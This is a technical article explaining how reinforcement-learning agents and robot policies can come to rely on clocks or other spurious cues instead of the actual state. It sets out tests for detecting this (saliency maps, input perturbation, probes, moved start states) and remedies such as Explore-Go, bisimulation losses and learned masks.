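An agent may fail from a new start state because the task is harder from there. To rule this out, researchers need another agent that succeeds from the same state. In the relay tests, the original agent almost always kept the robot upright from the states in which its successor failed. For some of the robot tests, the comparison is RageVLA. It completed 94% of LIBERO-PRO's swapped layouts in one group of tasks but only 36% in another, so difficulty may explain more of the other models' failures in the second group. For the new arm poses, the best of the ten original models reached only 50.3%, and some of the poses may be harder.

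Unfamiliar states are the most likely explanation for the relay failures. The agents' states barely overlapped, no clock was present, and the value estimates were lowest where agents failed. A cue could still have contributed, for example if an agent judged its place in a stride from its habitual posture. Lan and colleagues did not vary posture separately from the rest of the state, so their experiment can't show whether this happened.

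An experiment can show that a cue is responsible only if it changes the cue and keeps the start fixed. The Pong experiment comes closest, since it compared agents with and without the frame counter from the same new positions. The Sonic experiment with the black rectangle has a similar design, but its test levels were also new and the effect was much smaller.

Replay alone does not prove that a policy depended on a misleading cue. In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, Xu (2026) made objects heavier without changing the start position, for example by raising a mug's mass from 16.5 to 186.1 grams, and indicated the change in the image or the instruction. Most of the six models lifted the heavier objects in the same way as before, and success fell. The policies repeated the familiar movement because they made little use of information about mass.

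The photographs of cats and dogs raise the related possibility that a policy replays the nearest training example whenever its input is unfamiliar. An arm that reaches for an object's old location may have relied on the usual layout all along, or it may have replayed a movement from training because the scene was new. More varied starts would help in both cases, so the success of Self-Trajectory Augmentation and of rearranged demonstrations does not show which fault they corrected.

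## Detecting and preventing over-specified encoders

An encoder that relies on the timestamp and one that reads the state look the same in episodes that repeat the training conditions. Testers have to give the agent something it did not meet in training, such as an altered image or a new start state, to detect the fault. To prevent it, designers have to remove the timestamp or add training data in which the same timestamp appears with different states.

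### Saliency maps

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made saliency maps by blurring one small patch of the screen at a time. If u is the list of scores that the agent converts into action probabilities, the saliency of a patch is

S = ½‖u(original image) − u(blurred image)‖².

Researchers tested whether saliency maps can reveal that an agent plays well for the wrong reason. In three Atari games, they trained agents to imitate an expert player and added "hint pixels" at the top of each frame that encoded the expert's most probable action. Control agents saw random hint pixels. After three million frames, every agent scored at or above the human baseline, and the researchers could not distinguish the two groups by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly between the groups in all three games.

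Greydanus and colleagues also showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout. Without the maps, 48% thought the agent with informative hints had the more robust strategy, and 35% chose the control agent. With the maps, 26% chose the agent with informative hints, and 58% chose the control agent. The maps helped, but about four in ten students still chose the wrong agent or could not tell.

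The hint pixels were easy to detect because they gave the answer directly and the researchers knew where to look. A progress bar may be harder to detect. Blurring the end of a long bar leaves the end in roughly the same place, so the agent may still read almost the same time. If a recurrent network tracks time in its own memory, there are no pixels to highlight.

One of their strong Pong agents shows the difficulty. While setting up a winning shot, it responded to little on the screen except its own paddle, not even the ball. The researchers concluded that it was exploiting the game's determinism by carrying out a precise series of actions. The map did not show how the agent timed the shot. When they shrank the network's memory vector by 1%, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. They call this result preliminary because the agent might be sensitive to any disturbance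 at that moment.

### Changing one input

A more direct test changes one variable, leaves the rest of the input alone and compares the agent's action probabilities before and after. A common measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σ_a π(a | x) log[π(a | x) / π(a | x′)],

where x is the original input and x′ the altered one. If the change has no effect, D is zero. If it makes an agent with two actions switch from choosing one of them 95% of the time to 5%, D is 2.65.

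Suau used this measure to compare agents trained on Q-values with agents trained on advantages. In the Frozen T-Maze, Suau flipped the signal in the agent's stored observations and averaged D for each cell over 100 episodes. After 100,000 training steps, the Q-value agent largely ignored the signal except in the starting cell, while the advantage agent used it throughout the maze.

Suau's test checks whether an agent neglects a variable it needs. To find out whether the agent relies on a clock instead of the state, a tester needs two versions of the test. The first changes the clock and keeps the state, which should not affect the agent's choice unless the task has a deadline. The second changes the state and keeps the clock, which should change the agent's choice whenever the two states require different actions.

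The test can miss an agent's reliance on the timestamp if the tester picks the wrong values. In the three-state environment, the timestamp agent takes action 1 at steps 0 and 1, so changing the timestamp from 0 to 1 does not affect its action. Changing it from 1 to 2 reverses the action. A tester who tried only the first change would conclude that the agent does not use the timestamp, even though it relies on it entirely.

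The test can also give a false alarm. If two routes to a goal are equally short, an agent may switch between them when the clock changes without losing any return, so the tester should measure the return as well as D. A crude image edit can also change the agent's behavior because it looks strange, whatever time it shows. With a simulator, the tester can avoid this by rendering the same game position with a different counter reading.

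### Reading the time from the code

A probe is a small model trained to predict a quantity from an encoder's code. To test whether the code encodes time, the tester freezes the encoder, records its code at many steps and trains the probe to predict the step number. The tester then measures the probe's accuracy on new episodes.

This test can give a false alarm on ordinary episodes. In the three-state environment, the trained agent is in state 1 at every odd step, so a probe can tell odd steps from even ones even if the encoder reads only the state number. The tester therefore needs episodes in which the time doesn't predict the state. After many random actions, you can tell almost nothing from the state about whether the step number is odd or even. If the probe can still tell from a single code, the encoder must be using the clock.

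Even then, the agent may not use the information. Hüyük and colleagues repaired the Pong agent that saw the whole screen by retraining only its decision head, so any probe of its encoder would have been equally accurate before and after the repair.

A failed probe also proves little. A linear probe can miss time information that the code stores nonlinearly. A probe trained to predict the exact step number would do badly on the three-code timestamp encoder, whose output depends entirely on the time step but records only whether the step is the first, odd or even.

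Altering the code can show whether the agent uses what it contains. In *DR2*, Sun, Chen and colleagues set random dimensions of the code to zero in agents that three existing methods had trained to spin an object with a simulated finger. In many cases, the agents earned more reward with some dimensions zeroed. Sun and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that the codes contained harmful information. However, when testers try many random sets of dimensions, zeroing some of them will raise the score by chance, so testers should test the best sets again on fresh episodes.

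A tester could do something similar for a clock by removing the part of the encoder's output that a probe uses to predict the time. If the agent then handles new start states, the time was probably misleading it. If it does worse, the result is ambiguous, because the same part may also carry information about the state.

### Moving the start and holding the clock

The most direct way to test whether an over-specified encoder hurts performance is to start episodes in a new state while the clock begins at its usual value. Hüyük and colleagues did this in Pong by using idle actions that did not advance the frame counter. The test measures the agent's return, ideally against that of an agent trained from the same new starts.

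Testing each start state with several clock readings helps show whether an agent relies on the timestamp. An agent that uses the state does well with every combination, whereas one that relies on the timestamp does well only when the reading matches the start. If an agent fails from a new start at every clock reading, the cause is more likely to be an unfamiliar state or missing information.

This test can miss the fault if the new start requires the same actions as the old one, or if the system is so stable that differences between starts fade on their own. It also requires control of the clock, which the tester may not have if the agent counts steps in its own memory. In that case, the tester can instead let another policy play the first few steps, then hand over to the agent with its memory cleared. The agent's internal count then starts late, like the frozen counter in Pong.

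### Removing a known cue

The simplest remedy is to delete the cue from the agent's input before training. This worked for the frame counter in Pong, but only because the researchers knew about it. The agent without a counter still failed when the decorations changed. Deleting a counter from the screen also cannot stop a recurrent network from counting steps internally, and it removes information the agent needs if the task has a real deadline. In that case, keeping the clock and varying the start state is better, because the time then no longer predicts the agent's position.

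In *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Bertoin and Rachelson (2022) perturb the encoder's features without needing to know which ones are misleading. A layer after the last convolution randomly swaps neighbouring positions in the feature maps, but only during training. They reason that a good action usually remains good if the objects in a scene move slightly, so an agent that must cope with small shifts is less likely to memorise exact images.

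In the reported experiments, agents trained this way generalised better on Procgen than agents trained with other leading regularisation methods. In a separate test on handwritten digits, the layer raised a network's accuracy on a second dataset from 81.6% to 91.2%. But the layer changes where features appear, not their content, so an agent could probably still read a printed timestamp.

### Training from more start states

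Varying the start state during training lowers the reward of an agent that relies on the clock. If episodes in the three-state environment begin in each state equally often, an agent that knows only the time can earn at most 3.786 on average, compared with an optimum of 4.754. The encoder that outputs a random code on 10% of steps earns 4.474. The timestamp encoder earned more than this noisy encoder with a single start but earns less with three, so training now favours the encoder that reads the state.

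Weltevrede and colleagues developed Explore-Go, a method that varies the start state without a list of suitable states. Each training episode begins with a random number of exploratory steps, up to a fixed maximum. A separate policy selects these steps to reach unfamiliar states, regardless of the task's rewards. The main agent then takes over with a blank memory, treats its current state as the start, and learns only from the steps that follow. Testing omits the exploration phase.

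The researchers were interested in new levels as well as new starts. They point out that the two are equivalent if the observations reveal the full state. For example, an image of a maze that shows the walls, the goal and the agent is one state of a larger problem, so a new maze is a start state that the agent has not seen.

In the cross-shaped grid, ordinary PPO solved all four training episodes but failed against the white test background. PPO with Explore-Go learned to handle the white background too. None of its extra starting states had this background, but they meant that background colour no longer predicted the correct action during training.

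A larger experiment used Four Rooms, a grid world in which the agent must go through doorways to reach a goal. Agents trained on 200 layouts and were tested on 200 others that they could not have reached during training. Explore-Go improved the test results of both DQN and PPO, although PPO did worse on its training layouts.

Simply exploring more did not work as well. An alternative that kept exploring throughout training covered more combinations of states and actions than Explore-Go but did worse on new layouts, and its value estimates were less accurate. To estimate the value of a move, DQN uses

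r + γQ(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the agent would choose there. An exploring agent often does something else in s′, so it may never discover that its estimate for a′ was wrong. With Explore-Go, the agent tries to complete the task from each unusual state and can correct its estimates along the way. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not fully separate the effect of accurate values from that of varied data.

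Explore-Go also improved test performance in a first-person maze from the game *Doom*, where the agent cannot see the whole state, and in two simulated control tasks. However, *Explore-Go* (2024), an earlier paper on the method, found improvements in only some Procgen games. Most of the successful experiments involved reaching a particular state, and Weltevrede and colleagues leave other kinds of task to future work. None of their experiments deliberately gave the agent a clock, so they provide only indirect evidence that the method prevents encoders from relying on timestamps.

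One drawback of the method is that the main agent learns nothing from the exploratory steps. Clearing the agent's memory can also remove information it needs. For example, in the version of Key2Door where the key is invisible once collected, an agent that takes over near the door cannot tell whether the exploration policy has already picked up the key.

Self-Trajectory Augmentation, which restarts episodes from states in the agent's own past runs, works on the same principle. Sticky actions, random moves and large replay buffers also add variety, but they help only if they create situations where the cue is misleading. New starts are similarly limited if there are only a few and the agent can identify them.

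### Smaller codes

An over-specified representation has too many features, but making the code smaller may not fix it. Hüyük and colleagues reduced the code from its original 64 channels for the agent that saw everything in their coloured mazes. Decision regret fell as intended, but recognition regret rose, and the total loss in the grey test mazes did not improve. The smaller encoders had overfitted to the colour of the door and key, and their representations were now under-specified.

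Limiting the size of the code does not control which features the encoder keeps. Colour and position are equally good guides in the training mazes, so an encoder with room for only one can keep colour without performing any worse in training. A clock is even better suited to a small code, because on a fixed route a single number can replace the entire state.

Recognition regret increased only slightly until the code shrank to 16 channels. Hüyük and colleagues therefore suggest using 16, which leaves enough room for the critical features, and handling the irrelevant ones another way. But they could identify this size only by measuring regret in the grey mazes. A designer who doesn't know what the test will look like cannot choose the size this way.

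### Losses that specify what to keep

Bisimulation, which merges states only if their rewards and transitions match, offers a more precise criterion than size. Senapati and Hanna (2026), in *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, describe how later researchers turned this into a training loss that makes the distance between two codes reflect how differently the states behave. One form of this distance is

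d(s, s′) = |r(s) − r(s′)| + γW(s, s′),

where r is the expected reward under the current policy and W measures how far apart the next states are likely to be, using the same distance d. Two images of state 1 with different timestamps have a distance of zero, so the encoder should give them the same code.

The bisimulation loss would penalise an encoder that stored the exact step number, because that encoder gives state 1 a different code at every odd step. It would not penalise the three-code timestamp encoder, which on the training route gives every image of state 1 the same code and keeps the three states apart. An encoder that reads the number has the same loss on that route, so the loss can favour the encoder that reads the number only if the training data include other routes or starts.

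Hüyük and colleagues suggest that designers with an over-specified representation switch to an algorithm that learns invariances. They cite invariant policy optimisation (Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2021) but did not test it. The general idea is to train in several environments and keep only features for which a single decision head is optimal in all of them. If two of the environments start in states 0 and 1, the timestamp encoder fails this requirement because its optimal head differs between them.

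But this method also needs environments where the cue behaves differently. In the coloured mazes, the rule "red means north" works in every training maze, so the method would not reject it. The adversarial loss that hides temporal order avoids this problem by directly penalising information about time, but it may also remove the agent's location.

*Deep SPI* (2025) presents an algorithm that addresses the opposite fault, in which an encoder merges states that the agent needs to tell apart. The algorithm trains the encoder to predict the reward and the next code, and limits how far each update can change the policy. For most pairs of states that the agent visits, the paper proves that

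|V(s₁) − V(s₂)| ≤ K·d(φ(s₁), φ(s₂)) + ε,

where V is the value of a state under the updated policy, φ(s) is its code, d is the distance between codes and K is a constant. Smaller prediction errors make exceptions to this bound less likely. States with very different values must therefore have different codes.

In a toy maze, a corridor splits into a common upper branch and a rare lower one. At the end of either branch, moving right earns a reward of 1. Moving up earns a large reward in the upper branch but a much larger penalty in the lower one. PPO gave the two end cells the same code and always moved right, for a return of about 4.8. The new algorithm gave them different codes, moved up only in the upper branch and earned about 8. It also outscored PPO overall on 57 Atari games with sticky actions and idle starts.

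An encoder can satisfy the bound and still be over-specified. Two images of the same state have the same value, so their difference in value is zero and the bound holds however far apart their codes are. The guarantee also covers only states that the agent's current behaviour produces, so it excludes a start state that never occurs in training. It covers only small changes to that behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.99, no action may become more than about 1% more likely in one update.

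### Masks and decorrelated codes

Senapati and Hanna tried a simpler approach, in which the agent learns to scale down inputs that don't help. They multiply each input variable by a weight between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.5 and is trained with the rest of the network. They tested this on 12 simulated control tasks with 40 irrelevant variables added to the input. Half of these variables were random noise, and half were calculated from the agent's latest action.

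On average across the tasks, SAC, TD3 and PPO all learned better with the mask and came close to the performance of agents given only the relevant variables. Training the mask on either the actor's or the critic's error signal worked, but training one mask on both reduced returns almost to zero, which suggests that the actor and critic need different information.

None of the 40 variables was a clock. The mask removes variables that don't help in training, so a misleading clock would be harder to suppress, because it predicts the correct action on a repeated training route. In the one-dimensional example, features f and g both equal the state in training. If their weights and masks start at the same values, every update changes them equally, so the agent keeps both.

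Sun and colleagues apply a mask to the encoder's code instead of its input. First, they alter each image in two ways and calculate the correlation C_ij between dimension i of one code and dimension j of the other. The encoder then learns to minimise

Σ_i (1 − C_ii)² + λ Σ_{i≠j} C_ij²,

where λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. The first term makes each dimension agree across the two versions of the image, and the second discourages different dimensions from repeating the same information. A learned mask then gives more weight to the dimensions that help the policy.

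The tests covered 38 tasks, including 26 Atari games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1, the method's mean Atari score was 0.739, compared with 0.703 for the best earlier method in the comparison. This shows better learning from limited data, but it doesn't show better performance from new start states. On a repeated route, the time and the agent's position carry the same information, so the second term discourages the encoder from storing both separately, without favoring the position over the time.

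However, if the alterations to the images sometimes crop out or change the timestamp but leave the agent and its surroundings visible, the first term favours features other than the time. A designer could edit the timestamp deliberately, but would again need to know about it.

### A sequence of tests

An engineer who suspects an over-specified encoder could run the cheap tests first and retrain only if they show a problem:

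1. **Check whether the task needs a clock.** If the best action in the same situation changes with the time, keep the clock and vary the start states in training. Otherwise, remove any visible clock, provided that retraining is affordable.
2. **Move the start and hold the clock.** Use several starts that require different actions. If the agent does about as well as one trained from those starts, there is no sign of the fault there. If an agent trained from them also fails, the task may be harder from those states, and changing the encoder may not help.
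3. **Change the clock and hold the start.** If the return falls, the agent relies on the clock. Remove it or train with more varied starts. If nothing changes, use saliency maps to look for other cues, and clear the memory of a recurrent agent partway through an episode to check for an internal count.
4. **Freeze the encoder and retrain the head on many starts at once.** If this restores the return, the representation was over-specified for those starts, and the new head may be a sufficient repair. If it doesn't, the encoder has probably lost information. Retrain the encoder on varied starts, perhaps with an added loss for predicting rewards and next states, and do not shrink the code.
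5. **Test the repaired agent on starts and backgrounds that played no part in the repair.** If it fails on new starts, add more variety to the starts in training. If it fails only on new backgrounds, it may have switched to another cue, and the training data need more varied backgrounds.
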